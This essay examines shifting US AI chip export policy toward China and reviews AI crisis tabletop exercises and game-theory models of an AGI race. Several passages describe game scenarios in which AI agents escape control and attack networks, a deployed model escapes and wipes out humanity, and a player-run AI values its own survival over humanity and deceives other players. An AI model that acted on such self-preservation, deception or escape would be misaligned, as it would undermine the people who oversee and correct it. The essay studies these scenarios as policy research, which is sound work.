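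Much of the dispute is therefore about how many H200s China would buy. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that with no restrictions China would buy more than two million in a year. The American lead in installed computing power would then shrink from more than 10 times to between 1.2 and 5 times. McGuire thought three million possible, enough to at least triple the computing power that China could add in 2026. Phillips-Robins argued that a couple of hundred thousand would leave the lead largely intact, partly because many would replace chips that Chinese companies would otherwise have smuggled in or rented abroad.

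Actual deliveries to the mainland were below even his low case, so these sales did not cause the collapse of the American lead that opponents feared. The opponents' premise that limited computing power holds China back still looks sound. But Chinese developers have built powerful models without easy access to the best American chips, so controls may not stop Chinese progress.

The reversal also did harm regardless of how many chips reached China. Washington had spent years persuading Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to give up business in China for the sake of shared security. Phillips-Robins warned that they might now ask why they should keep doing so. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, who also contributed to the Council on Foreign Relations piece, argued that by imposing controls and then relaxing them, the United States had taught China to become self-reliant and to expect Washington to back down. If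 she is right, reimposing the same controls later will not restore the position the United States held in 2022, because China will have used the time to prepare.

### Other policies that turned

Other parts of US AI policy have been just as changeable. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In September 2026 he signed voluntary safety commitments with AI companies, and in December the White House said that six of them would hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The audits would partly restore the outside scrutiny that Trump had dropped, though they would cover companies' internal controls rather than review models before release.

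One of the six is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its standing with the government has changed even more sharply. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, after the company refused to lift its bans on their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anyone writing a scenario in 2025 about the government's use of AI in a crisis would probably have assumed that Anthropic's models were available.

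US relations with China also shifted in autumn 2026. When Trump and Xi met in September, Senate Democrats held a news conference to put pressure on Trump (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). The two governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Less than two months later, the US restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips, so a planner who had assumed either steady confrontation or steady rapprochement would have been partly wrong.

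### What planners could have seen

The clearest warning available in 2022 was the case of ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In April 2018 the first Trump administration banned American companies from supplying ZTE, nearly destroying it. Liu cites the ban as an early step in a long campaign of pressure. But within a month Trump announced that he was working with Xi to get ZTE back into business, and in July the Commerce Department lifted the ban after the company had paid a $1 billion fine. The H200 decision also involved Trump, contact with Xi, and a payment to the US government.

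Trump's treatment of Huawei was more mixed. He met Xi a month after blacklisting the company in 2019 and said American firms could sell to it again, then tightened the restrictions the following year. The record supports Sullivan's confidence in Trump's officials, several of whom wanted tougher measures, but it also shows that Trump was willing to trade those measures away.

By March 2024, a planner could also identify who might reverse the chip controls. Trump, by then the likely Republican candidate, had tried to ban TikTok in 2020 but now opposed a bill to force its Chinese owner to sell it. Nvidia's motive for opposing the controls was also clear, since it had twice redesigned its chips to keep selling to China.

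None of this made the H200 decision likely. Republicans in Congress wanted more controls, and the ZTE ban had punished one company for violations, whereas the 2022 rules were meant to hold back a whole country. A careful forecaster in 2022 might have given a rollback within five years a 10 to 20 percent chance. Even at those odds, a rollback would have been worth a scenario, because so much else in the plan depended on the controls.

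The planners could also have looked at the law behind their own policy, which did not require a later president to persuade Congress before changing the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau change its rules without prior notice or public comment. The Biden administration relied on executive authority to bring in the October 2022 controls quickly, and the Trump administration used the same authority to loosen them in January 2026 and tighten them in November.

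## Crisis exercises with officials and lawmakers

The 2022 exercise is still secret, but several organisations have published accounts of sessions in which officials, lawmakers, analysts or executives respond to a simulated AI crisis on behalf of their own government. RAND alone has held hundreds of these sessions. The accounts give a fair idea of what experienced people worry about in such a crisis and which government policies the designers allow to change.

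### RAND's Day After AGI series

RAND used its Day After method long before AGI became a policy question. In *Strategic Information Warfare*, a RAND study from the 1990s, national security officials and people from the telecommunications industry worked through attacks on computer networks during a regional crisis. Researchers had already used the method to study nuclear proliferation. Players join a crisis that has already begun, so they do not spend the session arguing about whether it could happen.

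Each game in the AGI series lasts two hours and has two turns and ten to 16 players. In most published runs, players act as the Principals Committee and end by advising the president, though some groups discuss the crisis as themselves. RAND's Rich Girven said the team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times by October 2025, for more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

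RAND started the series and pays for it from its own income and from gifts, including some from Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety. RAND says its donors have no influence over the findings. Because no government office commissioned the series, the researchers can choose scenarios that an administration might find embarrassing, but nobody in government has promised to use the results.

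### What players may assume

Smith and colleagues give RAND's default as "unless otherwise specified in the scenario, the realities of the current year persist". This holds fixed the tenor of American politics, the state of technology, relations between countries, known weaknesses in computer networks and every government policy that the scenario does not mention, even if the designers never considered it.

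US chip export policy changed several times in 2025. RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario over two months beginning that spring. In April the government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in May it dropped the diffusion rule, so two groups that met a few weeks apart may have assumed different chip policies. Smith and colleagues date the fictional attack to late 2025 or early 2026, and policy changed again in that period when Trump approved sales of the H200 to China on December 8, 2025. These changes hardly matter in a scenario about hijacked robots, but they would matter a great deal in one about a Chinese AGI programme.

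RAND also lets players depart from the interests of the post they represent and from "the model of any former or current occupant". Serving officials can then say what they think without guessing what their boss would do, and the results do not go out of date when the cabinet changes.

Under the role rule, players follow the committee's fixed procedure but give their own views rather than those of the real cabinet. RAND therefore learns what well-informed people would recommend, which may be far from what a particular government would do.

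The two rules keep current political conditions in the exercise but leave out the current politicians. Because nobody plays the president, the players could not produce an event like Trump's announcement of the H200 decision on social media. The designers would have to write it into the scenario.

### A Chinese moonshot

The published RAND scenario closest to the White House exercise is about a race to AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of it in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. In the scenario's first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company crosses a performance threshold that it claims amounts to AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

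Players first had to decide how much of this to believe. China's timetable rested on technical assumptions that nobody in the room could check, and the American company had an obvious reason to exaggerate. The players wanted the government to be able to assess such claims itself, at home and abroad, and to work out in advance how it would deal with the companies.

Players disagreed most about how bad it would be if China got there first. Some thought the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage, and they favoured a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. How much weight players gave to that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American developers but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

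Players who worried mainly about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI development or slow China's. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

Part of the disagreement was about what AGI meant. Predd and colleagues found that players' sense of how much time was left depended on how they defined it. A government could reduce this confusion before a crisis by agreeing on which measurable AI abilities should trigger which response.

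Players often recommended more capital and looser energy regulations to remove the bottlenecks holding back American companies. Some suggested giving the laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. China's worst bottleneck was chips, and how many a $200 billion budget could buy depends heavily on American policy. Under a strict ban, a Chinese programme cannot legally buy the best American chips at any price. If Washington allowed unlimited sales, half the budget would buy more than three million H200s at $30,000 each. Nvidia might not be able to make that many in time, but the 12-month target would look much more believable.

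Players could recommend tightening the controls to slow China down, or offering to loosen them to reach an understanding with Beijing. Under RAND's default, however, they would not learn halfway through the meeting that the president had already traded the controls away. If that happened, they would have to revise a plan that depended on the controls and explain the change to allies who had adopted similar ones.

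### Robots, and an attacker nobody can name

Robot Insurgency is the best documented scenario in the series. In it, a cyberattack of unknown origin turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents. Smith and colleagues describe the mix of players in each of the four runs.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
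| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Current and former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, 11 of them in the last run. Some were very senior, including former deputy secretaries, but in most runs the simulated cabinet consisted largely of analysts.

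The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and they wanted to respond forcefully enough to prevent Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If an AI agent had escaped control, they needed China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States would struggle to mobilise against China and seek its help at the same time.

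Players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over. Once they learned that AI agents were behind the attack, all four groups wanted to strike back but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Two groups discussed what to tell the public but could not agree. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

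All four groups also considered cooperation with China vital, and the players wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before any such crisis. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. No evidence links the agreement to the exercise. Under RAND's rule about the current year, a group that played the same scenario today would start with the agreement in place, unlike the 2025 players.

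Some of the findings follow almost directly from the design. The designers withheld the attacker's identity, so players predictably asked for better ways to identify attackers. All four groups wanted to shut down vulnerable machines, but in the scenario the government was already considering a shutdown. The finding that the responses were incompatible is more informative, because it shows the harm a wrong guess would do. One group also noticed that the AI agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that everybody's plan relied on. Planners could act on that even if they doubt the rest of the scenario.

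### From notes to findings

RAND's analysts use the notes to identify the judgements that the discussion depended on and the capabilities and plans that players asked for or implied they needed. This is a sensible way to collect ideas about an unfamiliar problem. If several groups of officials cannot say who would order a shutdown, or which systems it would cover, those questions probably need answers.

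The notes are much less useful for measuring opinion. Smith and colleagues often write that "many participants" held a view, without giving a number. They also pool the comments of officials and analysts, so a reader cannot tell whether a request came from a former deputy secretary or a junior researcher. RAND wrote the scenario, chose the players and interpreted the notes, so the researchers' expectations could have influenced the result at each of these steps. The researchers also adjusted the story and the options between runs, so the four runs are not exact repeats.

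The choice of players probably matters too. RAND began with officials whose offices worked on AI, added agencies that AGI might affect, and then invited people recommended by earlier invitees and its own experts. It also welcomed policymakers who had shown an interest in the subject. A group chosen this way is likely to know more about AI, and to take its dangers more seriously, than the committee that would meet in a real emergency.

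*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on ten runs of a crisis exercise with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or transforms them, and whether to restrict the models or pursue the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

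With that many participants, the result is decent evidence that informed people want better surveillance, but it is no evidence that surveillance would have contained the outbreak. Smith and colleagues plan to give later groups some of the capabilities that earlier groups asked for, such as rapid identification of an attacker, and see whether these help. This could come closer to showing whether such capabilities work, and a clear difference between the two sets of runs would be more useful than another list of requests. RAND also has other scenarios, including Cyber Surprise, which Girven named in October 2025 as the subject of a future report.

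### A symposium and a sales opportunity

Other organisations have run sessions with different players and looser rules. On April 8, 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, held one alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Its paper *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a scenario that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. Signs of foreign interference followed, and then indications that China might have achieved AGI. Participants played American bodies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors, including China.

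A player representing China can at least object when the Americans assume that Beijing will cooperate. But the institute's account doesn't describe any moves or decisions by either side. It gives only the questions the teams struggled with, such as how to verify intelligence and what response would be proportionate. One participant quoted in the account, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies. However, in 2022 the White House had begun classified planning for the arrival of AGI, which people at a university symposium would not necessarily have known about.

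The US Army had a more practical aim when it invited 14 technology executives to the Pentagon on April 27, 2026, for a half-day discussion of a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific. In the scenario, an adversary uses AI to attack Army networks repeatedly, adapting faster than human defenders can respond. Participants had to identify existing AI tools that would give the defenders a decisive advantage, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) named 12 of the companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and reported that two other participants had asked to remain anonymous.

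The exercise was not much of a game, since each executive offered suggestions and then took questions from officers and officials, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. Several of the companies sell cyber defences, so their advice that the Army should use more of them is weak evidence. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, left with a list of 19 points, none of them a product. He thought the most important was to decide how much risk to accept in using AI agents. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, suggested that the acceptable level of risk might be different in a conflict than in peacetime.

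Unlike RAND, the Army could act on what it heard. It had set money aside beforehand and planned to test promising tools within 30 to 90 days. Its first AI exercise, with about 15 chief executives in September 2025, had led to a programme for adopting AI in planning, budgeting and supply.

The task assumed that the companies would still be willing and allowed to supply the Army when the crisis came. Two months earlier, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. A second version of the scenario could have removed one important supplier on the first morning, and the Army would have learned how much its plans depended on that company.

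### Lawmakers against an AI agent

In July 2026, members of Congress played the US government in a war game about a crisis over Taiwan. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran the game for the House committees on homeland security and on competition with China. Republicans and Democrats played together, and an AI agent played Beijing. The organisers had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* reports that journalists saw a summary of the scenario but had to leave before play began.

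The scenario begins in summer 2027 with a Chinese military exercise that in effect quarantines Taiwan, while hackers prepare to disrupt the transport that American forces would need. Earlier in 2026, US intelligence agencies had said that China was not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027. But a scenario can be useful without being likely, and the players could not tell whether this one would end in an invasion.

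CSIS's *Red Kraken*, named after the agent, explains that each side in the game distributes a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets. Five are conventional, such as ports and freight railways. The other five involve AI or the information it relies on. Examples include cargo-routing software and prompt injection, in which an attacker tricks an AI system into following malicious instructions. A side wins a target if it has three more tokens there than its opponent.

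The lawmakers first spread their tokens widely. The agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days, which could be long enough to delay a military deployment. In the second move, the players protected the main transport hubs, so the agent kept attacking ports but also targeted the commercial software and technology firms that connect shippers with the military. In the third move, it attacked undefended logistics software and tried to corrupt the data used to schedule cargo.

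The rules explain part of this result. Suppose each side has 20 tokens and the defender puts two on every target. An attacker who knows this can put five on each of four targets and win all four. Mathematicians call this a Colonel Blotto game, and a defender who spreads resources evenly does badly against anyone who can see the allocation. The game is a good way to teach lawmakers that they cannot defend everything equally. It provides little evidence about how well real ports would withstand an attack, because the damage comes from the designers' model.

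CSIS also concludes that the game showed how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing. The agent's choices resembled known Chinese operations, but some resemblance was to be expected because it had learned from records of such operations. A harder test would be whether it could anticipate a Chinese operation missing from its training data. CSIS, which does this kind of work itself, nonetheless recommends that Congress pay for more games with AI agents and test draft laws against them.

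The premise was that China had already obtained AI comparable to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Before play, Representative Michael McCaul, who led the members taking part, told them that China was "three to five months behind us". Afterwards, he said it was "no longer months behind us" in a statement issued by the House Committee on Homeland Security, *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). A vivid scenario can easily leave people with the impression that they have learned a fact about the world, but nothing in this game could have justified the change, since the designers had given China those capabilities at the start.

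The starting point also left out the decision that members of Congress have most power over, which is whether to pass export-control laws. In the game, members played officials and advisers and chose which networks to defend, how closely to work with private companies and whether to move forces. That month, lawmakers were trying to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, partly to keep advanced chips from China. Once the game's crisis began, no such law could affect what China already had. A longer game could have started with the vote on the bills and shown members how their choice changed the opponent they later faced.

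### When the government has backed the company at fault

The exercises that come closest to making a government turn against its own policy took place in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions that used the Day After method in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

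The crisis begins when criminals use a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly supported and funded the company that makes the model. If ministers act against the company, they damage a business they have treated as a strategic asset and admit that they failed to govern it properly. They also cannot reliably assess the model themselves, so they depend on what the developer chooses to disclose about its risks.

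In the second turn, a competitor releases a model that is just as capable but has few safeguards. Its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are open, so anybody can download the model and run it where the developer can't monitor it. Ministers spent the first turn deciding how hard to press FlowGPT's maker, but that pressure no longer solves the problem.

The European designers gave a company's interests real weight against the government's, which is close to what Nguyen had in mind when she asked Sullivan about the private sector. In Two Moonshots, an American company asks for public support. The European scenario could almost be a sequel, since the government has already given the support and has reason to regret it.

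The officials came away wanting clear thresholds for declaring a national crisis, because without them they had spent time debating what they were facing. They also wanted independent experts who could evaluate a model. Shamir and colleagues suggest using public money as leverage, so that a government that funds a developer or buys its products gets more information in return. That would have helped in the first turn, but it would have been little use against the open model in the second, because the government did not fund its developer.

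The players could reverse their own policy, but they would decide to do so together, knowing the drawbacks. An official who learns of a reversal after the president has announced it is in a weaker position. That official may have plans, promises to allies and orders to companies based on the old policy, and has to work out quickly which still make sense.

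## Games that play both sides of the race

In Intelligence Rising, separate teams play the US government, the Chinese government and technology companies from both countries. A team that restricts chip exports or signs a treaty finds out how its rivals respond and can change its mind on the next turn. The players have mostly been researchers, students and people from companies and think tanks, so the game is weaker evidence than RAND's exercises of what officials would recommend.

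### How Intelligence Rising works

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried the idea in July 2017 as an unstructured role-play. A larger group gave it rules in 2019, and an online version followed during the pandemic. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*. Ross Gruetzemacher, a professor at Wichita State University who helped create it, told Axios that attempts to make it much shorter had not worked.

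There are usually four teams of two or three people. Two teams play the governments, one plays an American company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and one plays a Chinese company such as Tencent or Baidu. Each turn covers about two years, during which a team divides its research capacity among AI projects and may take two policy actions. A policy action can be almost anything the players think of, such as offering visas to AI researchers or blockading Taiwan. With only two actions per turn, a government team has to neglect most of its problems.

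The teams negotiate, then commit to actions without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator works out the results of all the actions together. Teams can keep an action or a research project secret, so a company can sign a treaty against risky research and continue that research in private.

Each team has a budget and scores for hard power, soft power and cyber power (roughly military force, influence and hacking). When a team attempts something difficult or another team resists, the facilitator considers these scores and often rolls dice. The facilitator also tracks global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10 and can fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

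Research follows a technology tree, a chart showing which advances a team must make before attempting others. One branch covers language and understanding of the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. New products cause problems such as disinformation or unemployment, which reduce stability unless somebody deals with them. At the fourth and highest level, a team can build radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Teams can fund safety research beforehand, but a dice roll usually still decides whether the system is safe.

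### What happened in 43 games

The evidence comes from three facilitators, who helped design the game and wrote the paper about it with Alexander Saeri. They were supposed to fill in a form after each game but did so for only 17 of the 43. Saeri, who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator their own forms as a reminder. Each facilitator then listed lessons separately, and the three sorted the lists into themes together. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators had been swapping experiences for years, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The paper also seldom gives the number of games in which something happened.

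Twenty-one of the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, eight online and none in China. Five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Of the other 38 groups, 22 were made up of academics, students or people taking courses. In at least 39 games, some of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

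The companies nearly always raced each other. They told governments that safety was important, but left most of the safety research until the end or tried to get somebody else to pay for it. No team ever delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. This is more worrying because many of the players knew a lot about the dangers. However, they made the decision at the end of a long game, when they had little left to lose and may have wanted to see what happened, whereas a real company would have to live with the result.

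Often, more than one team reached the top of the technology tree on the last turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending. If each of three systems had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, all three would be safe only about half the time.

Teams that were behind sometimes used military force or cyberattacks to stop the leader. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons. In around a third of the most recent games, China moved against Taiwan mainly because of computing power, and its forces seized the island's leading chip factories. The seizure set the American companies back a long way, but it helped China only if the factories could be restarted.

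Agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly were rare and fragile. In some of these games, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply or try to cheat. Usually at least one team tried to cheat, though this was harder if the teams had put more effort into verification. The best outcomes came when the teams recognised the problem early, built trust over years and agreed on strict inspections.

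After the games, the facilitators were more worried about a war over AI. They were also more willing to accept that China might win the race, provided an agreement protected the independence of Western countries, because the teams playing China tended to take safety seriously. Those teams' behavior is weak evidence of how the Chinese government would act, since no game took place in China and many players were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones.

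### From a chip embargo to an unsafe AI

TIME described one of these games, played in Paris. The 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, when the game had reached 2026, the US team blocked all chip exports to China. Gruetzemacher, who was moderating, told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

An embargo could plausibly make China more willing to invade Taiwan. A war would end China's access to advanced chips made there, but if an embargo has already cut it off, it has less to lose and might hope to capture the factories, or at least deny them to the Americans. An invasion would still do China enormous harm in other ways, and nobody knows how much an embargo would affect Beijing's decision. In the game, the moderator had to judge that.

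TIME does not report that China invaded. In the game, a series of breakthroughs brought human-level AI within reach by 2027, but no team spent anything on safety research that turn. Gruetzemacher warned the teams that an AI catastrophe would eventually happen unless a war came first. They still suspected each other and kept racing. In 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, used weaknesses in computer systems to escape human control, and wiped out humanity with nanotechnology.

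The players chose to block the chips, skip the safety research and deploy the model. The moderator and the rules determined the consequences, including the higher risk of war and an AI that could kill everyone. Readers who find the ending far-fetched can still learn from the choices. Informed people kept racing after an explicit warning because they did not trust each other, and the embargo is unlikely to have eased that distrust.

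### Giving the AI a player of its own

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a tabletop exercise based on the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The published scenario has two endings, one disastrous for humanity, and players explore what else might happen.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes a session with about a dozen players. One played the US president, another played the president's chief of staff, and a third represented everyone working on AI safety. Adler played the AI. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable at the pace of the original forecast.

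Adler began by rolling dice to determine the AI's values, since the organisers believe that nobody yet knows how to make an AI behave as intended. The resulting AI was not evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity if the two conflicted. Intelligence Rising usually uses dice at the end to decide whether the AI is safe, whereas the AI Futures exercise uses them at the start to set the AI's values, which a person then pursues for the rest of the game. This gives the other players a chance to notice the danger and the AI's player a chance to deceive them. Adler points out that a real superintelligence would plan better than he could, so it would be little comfort if the humans beat him.

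Runs with different assumptions about governments have ended very differently. In one, a highly competent US administration that was very worried about AI led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In another, China's government was worried and highly competent, while the other players behaved much as people expect their real counterparts to. The AIs easily won that game. China wanted a pause but had nothing to offer the United States, which was ahead and unwilling to stop. That game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time to catch up in computing power.

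Since each of these games was run only once, a bolder Chinese team might have done better. Still, China's weak position came largely from America's lead in chips. If Washington had sold China large numbers of H200s in the year before the game, Beijing would have had more to bargain with, but perhaps also more hope of winning the race.

### The race as a payoff table

RAND researchers have also modeled the race with a few numbers. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) imagine two countries that each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One or the other is certain to build AGI first.

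The winner receives A and the other country receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of winning falls below one half, to x. If either country accelerates, both lose an amount, c, which stands for dangers such as an uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers.

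The table gives one country's average payoff. Its rival faces the same table.

| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country stays at baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Country accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose the rival accelerates. The country then pays c whatever it does, so it may as well accelerate too and improve its chance of winning, which raises its payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B). Now suppose the rival stays at baseline. Accelerating brings the same gain, but it also causes the cost c, which the country could have avoided. It is worth accelerating only if

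(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be one quarter, so that the gain from accelerating is 20. If c is 10, the possible payoffs are:

- 60 if both countries stay at baseline
- 70 for a country that accelerates alone, and 30 for its rival
- 50 if both accelerate.

Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and end up with 50, although they could have had 60. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

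If the shared cost c rises to 30, a country that accelerates alone gets only 50, less than the 60 it gets when both hold back. Mutual restraint is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither country can gain by changing its choice alone. With these numbers, cooperation becomes stable once c exceeds 20.

Racing also remains an equilibrium. If the rival accelerates, a country gets 30 by joining in and only 10 by holding back. Joining in remains the better choice however large c becomes, because under the model's rules one country's acceleration brings the full cost on both. Preventing a race therefore requires convincing each government that the other will hold back, as well as that AGI is dangerous.

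The payoff table also shows how much trust the two countries need to cooperate. A country should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival holding back exceeds the gain from accelerating divided by c. That threshold is about 67 per cent (20/30) when c is 30, and 10 per cent (20/200) when c is 200. Countries need less trust to cooperate when the shared danger is greater, and inspections can increase how much they trust each other. Abraham and colleagues accordingly stress verification and a shared assessment of the risks. If Washington thinks c is 30 but Beijing thinks it is 10, Beijing will race, and Washington will race in response.

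They also consider a race of many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. Until it does, both countries profit from ordinary progress in AI. Suppose c is 10, as before, and each country must keep to one pace throughout. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint is stable as long as it earns each country at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference has to be at least 10. Restraint is therefore harder to maintain when governments believe AGI is close. Restraint may not earn more at all, because a company that rushes its products out could make more money before AGI arrives.

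In another RAND model, from Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the United States and China sabotage each other even though cooperation would give both the highest economic growth. The possibility of decisive new weapons or a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. So do repeated rounds, although in Abraham and colleagues' model repetition can help sustain restraint. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks to both countries that build up over time.

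In both models, enough shared danger can make cooperation worthwhile. This result is useful, but it doesn't measure how large the danger is or show whether the other government sees it the same way.

### Do the rules decide the result?

Intelligence Rising's creators believe that immensely powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous. TIME objects that this view is "baked into the game's rules". If the creators are wrong, the futures that players reach will have little to do with the real one.

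The objection is largely right about several of the published findings, which follow closely from the design.

| Finding | Rule that favours it |
|---|---|
| Governments react too slowly to AI | Companies' research keeps creating new problems unless governments act early |
| China is more consistent than the United States | The US team faces an election every second turn |
| China can nationalise its companies more easily | A US attempt has to pass extra checks for political or legal opposition |
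| AI transforms society quickly | The designers made progress faster than they expected it to be |

Running the game another 43 times would not provide more evidence that these rules are realistic. They may be, since American presidents face elections, and Congress and the courts might well obstruct a government takeover of Microsoft.

Other findings come from the players. The designers presented the Chinese government and the Chinese company as separate teams, but the people playing them usually sat together and planned as one team without being told to. This shows what a mostly Western group believes about Chinese companies, and those beliefs may be wrong too.

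The introductory slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, call the game "a sandbox for exploring futures", and its designers don't claim that it can predict the future. *Intelligence Rising*, a page by CSER, the Cambridge research centre where much of the work took place, says the game should let decision-makers "stress-test their assumptions". In Paris, Gruetzemacher said he hoped players would leave with a more visceral sense of how quickly things could go wrong.

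The last aim does not really answer the objection. A game that makes people feel the urgency of a danger is valuable if the danger is real, but it would probably make them feel much the same if it were not. Players may also mistake the designers' premises for discoveries, as in the lawmakers' game about Taiwan. Designers can make the same mistake. The facilitators grew more afraid of war as they watched attacks in games whose outcomes they had judged themselves.

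Exploration is a better defence, as long as the organisers vary the assumptions. They could run one set of games with fast AI progress and another with slow progress, or give half the groups a much safer technology, and see which behaviour persists. If players still refused to delay deployment when they had plenty of time and a better chance of success, the designers' beliefs about timing could not explain the refusal. The published study makes no such comparison. Its facilitators handled some actions differently, but the paper pools their experiences.

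A rule that pushes players towards the designers' opinion can also turn out to be accurate. The designers made AI progress faster in the game than in their own median forecasts, partly to get players to consider the possibility of rapid progress. By 2024 they had found the faster pace closer to reality. They were less accurate about companies, concentrating on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft and treating start-ups as outside shocks, although smaller firms went on to produce many of the best systems.

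The same objection applies to the formal models, where it is much easier to test. Abraham and colleagues assume that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and they say later work could change this assumption. Suppose that c is 30 if one accelerates and 60 if both do. A country whose rival is racing then gets 10 by holding back and nothing by joining in. Restraint is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium. Anyone can check this in a minute. In a role-playing game, a facilitator's judgement about Taiwan could matter just as much, but nobody can easily rerun the game with a different judgement.

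### When a team changes its own policy

The US team in Intelligence Rising can use one of its two policy actions on any turn to impose or lift export controls. In Paris it tightened them. None of the twelve groups of recurring behaviour that Gruetzemacher and colleagues identified involves a US team easing its own chip controls. Players who think they are in a race have little reason to help their rival, and no player represents Nvidia's interest in selling chips to China.

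The game forces one kind of change on the US team, through presidential elections. Every second turn, the facilitator rolls dice to decide an election, taking into account factors such as the economy, unrest over unemployment and foreign interference. If the other party wins, the new president may abandon the team's strategy. Under this rule, the officials in the 2022 White House exercise would soon have had to consider what another president might do with the chip controls.

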